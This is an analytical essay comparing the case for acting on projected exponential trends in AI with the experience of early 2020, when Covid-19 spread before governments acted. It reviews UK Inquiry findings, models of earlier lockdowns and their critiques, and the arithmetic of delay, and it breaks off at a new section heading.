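# Acting on projected exponential trends or waiting for observed harm when judging the risks of new technology

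## The two positions and the pandemic comparison

Governments sometimes have to judge a danger while its cause is still small and growing fast. A health ministry may count a few hundred infections, doubling every few days, while hospitals are still almost empty. A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) may learn that the length of the tasks AI systems can finish doubles every few months, while employment and public safety seem largely unchanged. In both cases, the government has to decide whether to act on the projection or wait for the damage. People debating this choice for AI often cite the weeks in early 2020 before Covid-19 had spread around the world.

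### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each period. Its doubling time, T, is then also constant, and if it starts at N₀, it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends the "rule of 72" for quick estimates: something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. At 10% a week the rule gives 7.2 weeks, and the exact answer is 7.3.

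An article in the review Inference compares a series that adds ten at each step with one that doubles, both starting at one. The last row of the table extends both series.

| Step | Adding ten each time | Doubling each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 31 | 8 |
| 5 | 51 | 32 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 201 | 1,048,576 |

The doubling series is the smaller of the two for five steps, so an observer who judged by size alone would worry about the wrong one. How long twenty steps take depends on the doubling time. A thousandfold rise takes a month if the doubling time is three days, and almost six years if it is seven months.

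Epidemics are at the fast end of exponential growth. In *Even mathematicians sometimes get it wrong*, an interview in the University of Basel's magazine Uni Nova, the mathematician Helmut Harbrecht works through estimates for Covid-19 in a population without immunity. Each infected person infects about 3.5 others, and each round takes about four days. One case leads to 3.5 new ones after four days, 12.25 after eight and almost 43 after twelve, a doubling time of a little over two days. Harbrecht admits that mathematicians also make mistakes with such calculations, because the steps eventually become so large that leaving out one makes the answer badly wrong.

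Small differences in the doubling time also make a large difference to long-range projections. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, an essay by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives seven months as the doubling time for the length of the tasks AI can do. It then rounds this to two doublings a year and arrives at a millionfold increase in a decade. Without the rounding, the increase would be about 145,000-fold. Either increase would be enormous, but the rounding makes the projection about seven times larger.

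None of these numbers measures harm. Realised harm is damage that has already happened and can be documented. Projected harm is damage that people expect if a current trend continues, but have so far seen little or none of. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* ("Apocalyptic thinking"), a Romanian account of a September 2026 New York Times essay, gives examples of both from AI. The realised harms it lists include a strike on a primary school in Iran that killed more than a hundred pupils, and it says that AI played a part in choosing the target. For projected harm, it cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that unemployment might rise as high as 20% within a few years. American unemployment was close to a record low when the essay appeared.

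### What each side holds

People who favour early action argue that under exponential growth, the present level is a poor guide to the level a few doublings later. Laws, testing laboratories and stockpiles take months or years to set up. If a government waits for clear damage before it starts, the problem will already be many times larger, and measures that would have worked earlier will no longer be enough. The lack of damage today is little reassurance, since the projection itself implies little damage at this stage. Bentham's Bulldog makes the point in terms of calculus, saying that the rate of change matters much more than the distance covered so far.

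The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, adds an argument from track records. He writes that the people who assumed a decade ago that the curves of AI progress would keep rising were right, and the people who sounded reasonable were wrong. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Bregman contrasts him with the AI critic Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. This comparison is good evidence against confident announcements that AI has peaked, but weaker evidence about sceptics in general, since Zitron is one commentator and an easy target, and many sceptics never predicted that capabilities would stop improving.

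Those who favor waiting argue that growth in a finite world eventually slows, and that nobody can tell from the early part of a curve when it will. A more capable tool hurts nobody until people use it, and adoption takes time because companies, budgets, courts and habits change slowly. Early measures are sure to have drawbacks, while their benefit may never come, and officials busy with speculation have less time for people the technology is already hurting. Later decisions are also usually better informed.

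In *AI anxiety*, from February 2026, the economic commentator James Pethokoukis argues that new technology comes into use slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and fewer than one in five American business establishments were using AI when he wrote. He also borrows the economist Charles Jones's image of a system of connected pipes, in which the narrowest pipe limits the flow. Cheap computer code does little for output if companies still have to wait for power or regulatory approval.

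The best-known people on this side want rather different policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor policies that make society more resilient however AI develops over restrictions based on a forecast of superintelligence. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru want lawmakers to address the harm companies are causing now, and regard talk of future catastrophe as a distraction from it.

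Most participants hold a mixture of the two positions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that AI progress may level off and that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid. Bregman grants that the world still feels fairly normal. Writing from India in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that the heads of AI companies have self-serving motives for calling for a slowdown, but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

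One reason for the mixtures is that the dispute contains three questions that people often treat as one: whether the trend will continue, whether it will cause harm if it does, and whether acting now is the right response. Each needs different evidence. Whether AI keeps improving depends on things like chips, money and algorithms. Whether the improvement hurts people depends on who uses the systems, for what, and with what safeguards. The case for acting now depends on whether effective remedies exist, what they cost, and whether they would still work later.

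An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A virus may spread exponentially and give nearly everyone only a mild cold. Pethokoukis grants rapid progress in AI for the sake of argument but doubts that the economy will change as quickly. Someone who is sure of both the trend and the harm can still oppose a particular law because it would prevent none of the harm. Someone who thinks the trend will probably stall can still support precautions that take little money or effort, because a modest chance of a very large loss is worth some insurance. Bregman's track records are evidence about the trend but do little to settle whether harm will follow. The New York Times essay that Antena 3 relays makes the same distinction, reporting that forecasters did well on programming and mathematics, where fixed rules govern the work, but were far too aggressive about employment and economic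 growth.

### How early 2020 became the standard comparison

The comparison comes from what people in technology remember of the pandemic's first weeks. In February 2020 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put up a "No Handshakes" notice at its entrance, and people heckled it. Two weeks later, The Japan Times (2020) reported that cases had still been rare outside China when the notice went up, and that outsiders could easily dismiss it as Silicon Valley self-importance. By the time of that report, several American cities had declared a state of emergency.

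In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2020) apologised at the end of March to a friend who had written to him on 4 February and whose parents had both since caught the virus. He wrote that he had seen the exponential growth coming but had failed to warn her adequately because he was afraid of ridicule.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tells a similar story about his own company, whose staff took the virus seriously in early 2020 and were mocked for it. Applied to AI, the story becomes an argument that people who work with exponential curves every day recognised one early, so the public should listen when they describe another. The Andreessen Horowitz episode suggests that the mockery was real. But being right about a virus is limited evidence of being right about AI, and the people warning about AI also sell AI products.

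The first careful use of the comparison for AI policy was about institutions. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, took up a debate among researchers about "takeoff", the passage from today's AI to systems that transform the world. She used fellow researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy would therefore grow by an average of about 19% a year over four years before annual growth first reached 100%.

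Many researchers had found a slow takeoff reassuring because it would leave time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna answered that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had made little use of them. Governments had learned some lessons from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to adapt them to a virus that people without symptoms could pass on. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as "just like the flu". She concluded that, unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might be little safer than a fast one.

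Krakovna labelled the post "fairly speculative". In it, she argued that gradual change gives institutions an opportunity that they cannot be relied on to take. This claim is narrower than the ones that came later, and it does not depend on AI following an exponential curve. When she reviewed the post after the Omicron variant had appeared, she added more failures, including travel bans that Canada and Britain introduced when the variant was already spreading within their borders. But she also noted that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers that resemble earlier ones.

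By 2025 the emphasis had moved from institutions to the exponential trend. In September of that year Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared commentators who saw AI as a bubble to the politicians and journalists who had kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility after case numbers had made its scale predictable. He used the comparison to argue that intelligent people overlook an obvious trend when its present level is unimpressive. His main evidence was the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Schrittwieser extended the trend and forecast that AI models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026.

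The philosopher William MacAskill has drawn the same parallel. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* retells his account, in which many effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) expected the virus to infect millions while it was still confined to Wuhan. In the same account, the press was reassuring readers that only about 300 people outside China had caught it. The essay names none of these forecasters and gives no dates, so readers have to take their foresight largely on trust.

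Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, wrote the version of the pandemic comparison that reached the general public. His essay on the social network X had over 75 million views within days, according to the technology writer Om Malik in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*. The shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), begins with "Think back to February 2020". Shumer recalls how the world changed in about three weeks, and says AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

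Shumer argues that work will change soon. He describes giving an AI a task in plain English, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished software, and he expects law, finance, medicine and other professions to go through the same within one to five years. He insists that this is not a prediction, because it has already happened to people in his own job. That is true of his account of programming, but extending it to other professions is a projection. In the longer original, which Business Today's *If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming* quotes, Shumer also argued that change would come quickly because progress compounds once AI contributes to building AI. He cited OpenAI's report that early versions of a new model had helped debug its own training.

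Shumer's advice is for individuals. He tells readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful with debt. He uses the comparison with February 2020 to warn about being caught unprepared, and says little about governments. A reader could accept all of this without having a view on whether AI needs new laws.

Replies came immediately, and several accepted Shumer's premise. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI completes long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, agreed that AI is growing exponentially but rejected the analogy because Covid cases had followed an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off. He expects people to experience AI as a series of such curves, with time to adjust.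 Other replies questioned Shumer's credibility. Malik reports that in 2024 Shumer had promoted his own model as the world's best open-source model, that independent researchers could not reproduce its results, and that he apologised. That is a reason to discount his personal testimony, though Schrittwieser's argument from published measurements does not depend on it.

Krakovna and Schrittwieser rely much more than Shumer on the historical claim that the information was available by February 2020 and those in charge did too little with it. But according to the New York Times essay, as Antena 3 describes it, by then China had imposed military-style quarantines, American officials had restricted travel, and American researchers had already designed the vaccine.

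## What was known and done in early 2020

On 7 January 2020, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh received a report by Wuhan's health committee on 59 suspected patients in the outbreak there, seven of them critically ill. The first cases dated from mid-December. The Chinese authorities announced the same day that the cause was a coronavirus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the epidemiologist's recollections as *Sounding the Alarm* (2023).

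Usable estimates of how fast the virus spread followed within weeks. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each person infected up to 18 January had passed it to 2.6 others on average, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.5. An outbreak grows when this average, called the reproduction number, is above one. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a model to English deaths, hospital records and blood tests, and estimated a reproduction number of 2.8 for a population without immunity. The early estimate was close to this, but a virus at the low end of its range would have been much easier to stop.

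Severity was harder to judge. In *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus*, Jeremy Konyndyk (2020) reported on 4 February that hospitals in Wuhan were turning patients away at the end of January. The world had more than 11,000 confirmed cases by then, but no other country had seen conditions like those in Wuhan. The physician Krutika Kuppalli and a co-author soon reported more than 24,000 cases in 25 countries and over 490 deaths. Dividing deaths by cases gives a fatality rate of about 2%, which could have been too low, because some patients had yet to die, or too high, because doctors had missed mild infections. Knock and colleagues later estimated that about 1% of the people infected in England at the start of the first wave died.

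The largest unknown was how far the virus had already spread. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, fitted a model to British deaths up to late March and had to set the start of sustained transmission in the United Kingdom at 29 January. Nobody could see this at the time because the country was testing very few people.

European governments acted in March. The dates below come from Knock and colleagues, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, and *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* by Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022).

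| March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | First Covid-19 death in England |
| 9 | Italy begins Europe's first national lockdown |
| 11 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |
| 12 | Britain asks people with a new cough or fever to isolate themselves; Ireland locks down |
| 13–16 | Albania, Poland, Spain, Serbia, Austria, the Czech Republic and Lithuania lock down |
| 16 | Britain advises social distancing and household quarantine |
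| 23 | Britain announces a mandatory lockdown |

### The United Kingdom's "lost month"

Baroness Hallett chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official public investigation of Britain's response. In the *Module 2 Report* of November 2025, she judged that the response of the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which control their own health policy, was "too little, too late". She called February 2020 a lost month. Scientific advisers knew by then that China had many more serious cases than it was officially reporting and that the virus had spread beyond the country. The governments also had a "reasonable worst case" in which the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. Hallett criticised them for hardly changing the pace of their work in response.

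Part of the reason was reassurance from inside government. The Inquiry blames misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic. Because testing was limited, ministers saw few cases, which made both easier to believe. This reassurance probably did more harm than soothing newspaper articles, because the people making the decisions relied on it.

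Some of the caution among outside experts was about containment measures more than the virus itself. Evidence Aid's *How worried should we be about the Novel Coronavirus?*, a commentary from the early weeks of the outbreak, warned that sealing off cities would push people to escape by back roads and hide their symptoms. But it also called quarantine essential in all epidemics and supported it for Americans returning from Wuhan. Readers could take the commentary as a reason for calm or as advice on how to act well.

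Britain's first plan was to slow the spread without stopping it. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had thought, and that the plan risked overwhelming hospitals. The government issued its advice on distancing on 16 March and ordered the lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concludes that if the advice had come earlier, when there were fewer cases, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. She also rejects the view that the lockdown was a mistake, writing that by 23 March the governments had no choice, although their own earlier inaction had put them in that position.

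Hallett says that the Inquiry does not advocate lockdowns and that governments should avoid them if at all possible. She argues that if governments act early, weaker measures may still be enough. That claim remains a conjecture. Britain's advisory measures were in place for only a week before the order to stay at home replaced them, so nobody could measure what they would have achieved alone.

In March, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Public urged to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests* (2020), compared Wuhan with Guangzhou, which had introduced controls earlier in its outbreak. At its peak, Guangzhou needed one-hundredth as many intensive-care beds as Wuhan. On Wuhan's worst day, its critically ill patients would have filled every intensive-care bed in an American city of the same size. Guangzhou's decisions were not the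 only difference between the two cities, because the outbreak began in Wuhan and other cities could learn from what was happening there.

### The argument at the time

On 26 January, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb made the most sweeping case for early action in a two-page note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. They called for restrictions on movement while little was known about the virus, arguing that this ignorance was itself a reason to act. They expected early figures to be too low, because averages from small samples tend to miss the few "superspreaders" who cause a large share of infections, and because deaths come weeks after infection. Uncertainty about how the virus behaved was another reason for caution, since checking travellers' temperatures at ports would not work if people without symptoms could pass it on.

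They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to such threats. Humanity would very probably survive any one pandemic, but if it keeps running a small risk of ruin, its chance of escaping every time falls toward zero. They accepted that restricting travel would cause some losses, but wrote that routinely failing to restrict it would eventually lead to ruin.

Several of the note's practical warnings came true. People without symptoms spread the virus, and Britain's system for tracing contacts was much too small for a pandemic. The claim that early figures would be too low was less accurate. The January estimate of the reproduction number was nearly right, and the crude death rate of about 2% was roughly double what Knock and colleagues later found in England, because missed mild cases had raised it more than delayed deaths had lowered it. The argument about ruin is difficult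 to check against 2020 because it implies the same response to any fast-spreading new pathogen, whether or not the pathogen turns out to be dangerous.

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford, made the opposite case on the health news site STAT on 17 March, a day after Britain issued its advice on distancing. In *A fiasco in the making?* (2020), he argued that governments were taking drastic decisions without reliable data. Three months into the outbreak, he wrote, no country had tested a representative random sample of its people, so nobody could say what share of infected people died (quoted in The College Fix, *'Like an elephant being attacked by a house cat'*). In the closing lines, which MedicalBrief reprinted, he warned that the consequences of lockdowns lasting months or years were entirely unknown and might put billions of lives at stake. He compared such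 a decision to jumping off a cliff, and said it needed some data on the chances of landing safely.

Lipsitch (2020) replied in STAT the next day with *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed with Ioannidis that the data were poor, and pointed out that the United States had tested fewer people per head than almost any other rich country, but he disagreed about what to assume while the data were missing. He had given his own answer a week earlier, at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) press conference with Marc Lipsitch* (2020), where he said that every place in the United States either knew it had many cases or had not looked, so places that had not looked should assume they had many cases too.

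His other reason was the delay between infection and serious illness. Reporters on another press call at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health heard that people who become critically ill typically do so about three weeks after infection. Hospitals would therefore see no relief until about three weeks after restrictions began to work, so decisions had to be based on how bad things would be by then. Lipsitch could support his projections with the harm already seen in Wuhan's hospitals, and by mid-March journalists were also reporting on strained hospitals in Iran, Italy and Spain.

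Ioannidis's guesses about the virus proved too optimistic. According to the medical website Science-Based Medicine, he speculated in the STAT article that Covid might be less deadly than flu. In another article, he wrote that governments could have prevented tens of thousands of flu deaths by spending some of the resources going into extreme measures on flu vaccination. The 1% death rate that Knock and colleagues found is about ten times the figure commonly given for seasonal flu. By late May the United States had recorded more than 93,000 deaths, even with restrictions in place.

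Ioannidis's complaint about the data was sounder. Random testing is the right way to measure an infection that many people carry without noticing, and Britain later built such a survey. But the pilot was only producing results in late May, two months after the lockdown began. Deaths in a country's own hospitals would have shown its government the death rate before the survey did. Ioannidis's article is a good argument for starting such a survey in February, but a weaker one for delaying restrictions in March until it was finished.

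### Estimates of acting a week or two earlier

Several groups of researchers have tried to calculate the harm caused by the delay. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the epidemic county by county in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. According to a summary from Johns Hopkins, they modelled 311 counties with more than 400 cases individually and combined the rest into 16 groups. They used reported infections and deaths, and data on people's movements, to estimate how transmission fell once restrictions began in mid-March. They then reran the model with the same fall starting earlier.

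Starting control measures a week earlier would have prevented an estimated 54% (range 44% to 64%) of the deaths recorded by 3 May. WHYY's *U.S. could have saved 36,000 lives* puts this at about 36,000 people. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented an estimated 83%, or about 54,000 deaths.

According to The Day's *Study*, the model simply shifts the timeline of the country's response. Its main weakness is that it assumes Americans would have stayed at home as readily on 1 or 8 March as they did on 15 March. They might not have done so without the extra week or two of alarming news. The model therefore estimates the benefit of an earlier response of the same strength, but doesn't show whether any government could have achieved one.

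The figure for England that newspapers repeated most came from Knock and colleagues. Their model divides the population by age and stage of infection, and treats care homes and hospitals separately. They fitted it to each of the seven health-service regions before changing the date of the lockdown. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600. The range around the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. Locking down a week later would have raised the total to about 132,800.

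According to the Inquiry's executive summary, modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or soon after 16 March would have reduced deaths by 48%, or about 23,000. Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty of the result and misdescribed the scenario. Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the study, confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded that "established" was too definitive, but maintained that the broader finding, that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, rested on all the evidence.

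The correction matters more than his reply suggests. The estimated 23,000 fewer deaths would have come from changing the entire sequence, with distancing advice from about 9 March and a lockdown from 16 March. Nobody has shown that the earlier lockdown alone would have prevented that many deaths.

Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method, partly because many people distrust the assumptions in complicated epidemic models. They found that confirmed cases in England multiplied by about 1.21 a day before any measures took effect, by 1.06 once the voluntary measures did, and by 0.96 once the lockdown did. They then moved both changes in growth a week or two earlier and simulated each version 100,000 times.

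Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and shortened the full lockdown needed from 69 days to 35. Their estimate is higher than that of Knock and colleagues, probably because of care homes. Arnold and colleagues applied one ratio of deaths to cases throughout, although they admit that general restrictions would have protected care-home residents less than other people. Knock and colleagues found that infections in care homes were still rising during the lockdown.

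| Study | Place and period | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | United States, to 3 May 2020 | 54% fewer deaths (about 36,000) | 83% fewer (about 54,000) |
| Knock and colleagues | England, to 1 July 2020 | 47% fewer deaths (about 23,000) | No estimate |
| Arnold and colleagues | England, to 1 June 2020 | 74% fewer deaths (about 34,000) | 93% fewer (about 43,000) |

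Researchers found similar effects elsewhere. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, cites a German study in which moving the start of distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes largely from the arithmetic of exponential growth. When cases grow by 21% a day, they almost quadruple in a week, so any model that starts the same measures a week earlier will remove roughly three-quarters of them. The models also share the assumption that the measures caused the slowdown.

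All three studies in the table also stop counting in the spring or early summer of 2020. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, which could have made the second wave larger unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner. Some of the deaths counted as prevented by July might therefore only have been delayed. Delaying infections would still have helped considerably, because doctors got better at treating the disease over the first wave and Britain began vaccinating in December.

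### Behaviour before the orders

Critics have mainly questioned the assumption that government measures caused the slowdown. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) worked backwards from deaths rather than using case counts, which depend on how many people get tested. Hospitals and registrars record deaths reliably, and several studies had measured how long fatal infections last, so Wood could infer when the people who died had caught the virus. By this method, fatal infections in Britain were already falling before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown.

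In a later presentation, Wood, Wit and colleagues noted that British deaths had peaked by 10 April. The studies Wood used imply an average of about three and a half weeks between infection and death, which puts the peak of infections at roughly the middle of March. Sweden never had a full lockdown, and its fatal infections began to fall only a day or two after Britain's.

Wood also criticised how an influential earlier model had credited lockdowns. It allowed the transmission rate to change only on days when a government announced a new measure, so it could hardly show that people had changed their behaviour for other reasons. Knock and colleagues made a milder form of the same assumption. In their model, the transmission rate moves gradually but can change direction only at the dates of important policy changes. This is one reason to be careful with their finding that only national lockdowns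 reliably brought the reproduction number below one.

*Estimating time-dependent contact* modelled three lockdowns in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. In most of its scenarios, starting them a week or two earlier would have prevented many hospital admissions. But shifting the second lockdown by a week had no clear effect, and people had already been reducing their contacts before it began.

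Comparisons across many places find a much smaller benefit from earlier orders. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared how long regions took to reach their peak. The date of the order made only about a day's difference when timing was treated as a continuous variable, although the regions that acted latest took distinctly longer. A critic of the Inquiry, writing in UnHerd (2025), calls the figure of 23,000 "simply not credible". The critic cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study which found that countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths.

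These comparisons have a serious problem too, because a study that sorts countries by lockdown date will put some of the worst-hit ones in the "early" group and make early action look useless. Italy, for example, locked down before any other country in Europe because its hospitals were already in trouble. The outcome in the English models depends on how far an epidemic has progressed when people change their behaviour, and a calendar date measures that poorly.

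Wood's result is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that delay was harmless. If voluntary changes in behaviour made infections start falling in mid-March, the same changes a week earlier would have kept the peak much lower. Together with the regulator's correction, his work supports crediting the fall to these earlier changes rather than to compulsion, though governments also influence behaviour through what they tell people. Wood's evidence is fairly consistent with Hallett's belief that a lockdown might have been avoidable, but less so with her finding that it was necessary on 23 March.

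### What the measures cost

The lockdowns did great harm, and nobody has measured it on the same scale as the deaths they prevented. Hallett writes that they halted ordinary childhood, delayed the diagnosis and treatment of other diseases, widened inequalities and severely affected mental health. She also finds that ministers did not seriously examine the effects of school closures before ordering them. Her findings on the timing of the lockdown include the figure of 23,000 deaths but no figure for these harms. The "Stay at Home" slogan also discouraged some people from seeking medical help.

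Wood reports that Britain's economic output fell by about 9.9% in 2020 and Sweden's by about 2.9%. Restrictions cannot explain all of the difference, since Britain also had a worse first wave and frightened people spend less whatever the rules are. But Sweden shows that a government could rely mainly on milder measures at much lower economic cost, at least in circumstances like Sweden's.

Wood also compared the loss of life from the epidemic with the loss associated with economic hardship. He estimated that Britain would have lost about 3 million years of life in a minimally controlled epidemic. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer people had widened by the equivalent of 9 million years, and the economic shock of 2020 was larger. Britain usually pays up to £30,000 for a medicine that saves one year of life, and Wood estimated that the pandemic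 measures cost around ten times that per year saved. He cites an official projection in which extra government borrowing peaked at £660 billion, or £220,000 for each of the 3 million years.

Wood's figures are rough, and he presents them as grounds for concern about whether the response was proportionate. Some of the borrowing would have happened without restrictions, because an uncontrolled epidemic would also have closed businesses and reduced tax revenue. The figure of 9 million years depends on attributing the wider gap to the financial crisis, which is plausible but hard to prove. Still, his comparison shows that the studies of earlier lockdowns are incomplete, because they count only deaths from Covid.

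If Arnold and colleagues are right that starting lockdown a week earlier would have halved the time spent in it, children would also have missed less school and businesses would have lost less income. Delay would then have caused many of the losses that critics attribute to early action. The strongest objection to acting early is that a government may impose long restrictions against a danger that never arrives, but that did not happen in Britain in 2020.

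### One case, chosen afterwards

People remember the warnings of early 2020 because they proved right. They tend to forget false alarms, and experts have greatly overestimated some earlier outbreaks. The pandemic alone therefore cannot show how often an early projection deserves action, which would require examining the warnings that failed as well as those that proved right.

In the autumn of 2020, ministers in Britain had better data, more tests and repeated warnings of a second wave, but the Inquiry finds that most of them acted late again. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week lockdown on 23 October. Scotland acted quickly with strict local measures, saw cases rise more slowly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Missing information cannot fully explain the delay in the spring if governments delayed again once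 they had the information. This supports Krakovna's point about institutions, though the evidence comes from one virus in one country.

Early 2020 was also an unusually favourable case for acting on a projection. Doctors understood how respiratory viruses spread, keeping people apart was a known remedy that governments could later reverse, and countries outside China could see the damage elsewhere first. When a company releases an AI model worldwide on a single day, no country can see the harm elsewhere first, and people disagree about what harm to expect and how to prevent it. The example supports early action most directly where the conditions of early 2020 hold.

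A good outcome does not prove that a decision was good. When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, Britain's governments had no detailed plan for a virus that could escape the vaccines. Omicron was milder than earlier variants, and the vaccines still gave some protection, although more than 30,000 people died with Covid in the United Kingdom between November 2021 and June 2022. Hallett still criticises the governments, because a more severe variant would have been disastrous and they could not have known they would avoid one. By the same standard, closing a country's borders in January 2020 against a virus that then died out might have been a reasonable decision, even though people would have remembered it as a false alarm.

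## What a delay costs when growth is exponential

The arithmetic behind the estimates for an earlier lockdown is also the central argument for acting early on AI.

### The delay formula

If a quantity has doubling time T, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a delay of length L, whatever its starting level. Over a delay of one doubling time, a hundred cases become two hundred, and a million become two million.

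Because growth compounds, a small change in its rate soon has more effect than an equal percentage change in something that doesn't compound. Kucharski pointed out in January 2021, when the Alpha variant was spreading in Britain, that a virus that is 50% more transmissible soon kills more people than one that is 50% more deadly. The deadlier virus causes only 50% more deaths, while the more transmissible one gains another 50% with every round of infection and after five rounds has infected more than seven times as many people as it otherwise would have.

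Damage usually appears some time after its cause. If the cause doubles every T years and the damage lags it by D years, the cause has grown by a factor of 2^(D/T) when the first damage appears. If a government then takes L years to respond, the cause will have grown by a factor of 2^((D+L)/T) in total.

Suppose infections double every three days and one infected person in a hundred dies, 21 days after catching the virus. The first death implies that about 100 people had caught it three weeks earlier. Infections have doubled seven times since, so the total is now about 12,800. About 128 of these people will die even if the virus stops spreading that day.

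| Days after the first death | Deaths so far | People infected so far | Deaths to expect among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,800 | 128 |
| 3 | 2 | 25,600 | 256 |
| 9 | 8 | 102,400 | 1,024 |
| 18 | 64 | 819,200 | 8,192 |

*The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* puts the average time between a country's first death and its lockdown at nine days, during which a typical epidemic grew more than tenfold. England took 18 days. The last row of the table probably overstates the growth in England, because people there were already reducing their contacts before the lockdown.

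### Checking the example against March 2020

A death rate of 1% is consistent with Knock and colleagues' later estimate for England. The lag should perhaps be a little longer, since the studies Wood used imply an average of three and a half weeks.

The doubling time is less certain. In Austria, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States, confirmed cases doubled every two to three days before the lockdowns, according to *Pandemic infection rates are deterministic but cannot be modeled*. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* gives 1.9 to 2.9 days for eight locations. These figures may be too short, because confirmed cases rise faster than infections while a country is expanding its testing. Arnold and colleagues found growth of 21% a day in England, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 days. Britain's official advisers were assuming five to six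 days.

The next table shows how many people would have caught the virus by the first death under each of these assumptions, with a death rate of 1% throughout.

| Doubling time | Lag of 21 days | Lag of 24.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 days | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| 3.6 days | 5,500 | 10,700 |
| 3 days | 12,800 | 28,700 |
| 2.5 days | 34,000 | 89,000 |

An adviser who thought infections were doubling every 5.5 days would have estimated about a ninth as many infections as a doubling time of three days implies.

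All of these figures should also be lower because the time from infection to death varies, and in a growing epidemic the early deaths come mostly from the quicker cases. If half of those who die do so after 14 days and half after 28, the average is still 21 days, but at a doubling time of three days the first death implies only about 4,900 infections. Chance also partly determines when a single death occurs. The example is therefore right about the order of magnitude, but "several thousand infections, and possibly tens of thousands" would be more accurate than 12,800.

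Measures also take time to show results. Austria locked down on 16 March, but its confirmed cases still doubled over the next three days. Starting from 23 March, they took seven days to double. If a government waits to see whether a mild measure has worked before adding a stronger one, that wait adds to the delay.

### What the argument depends on

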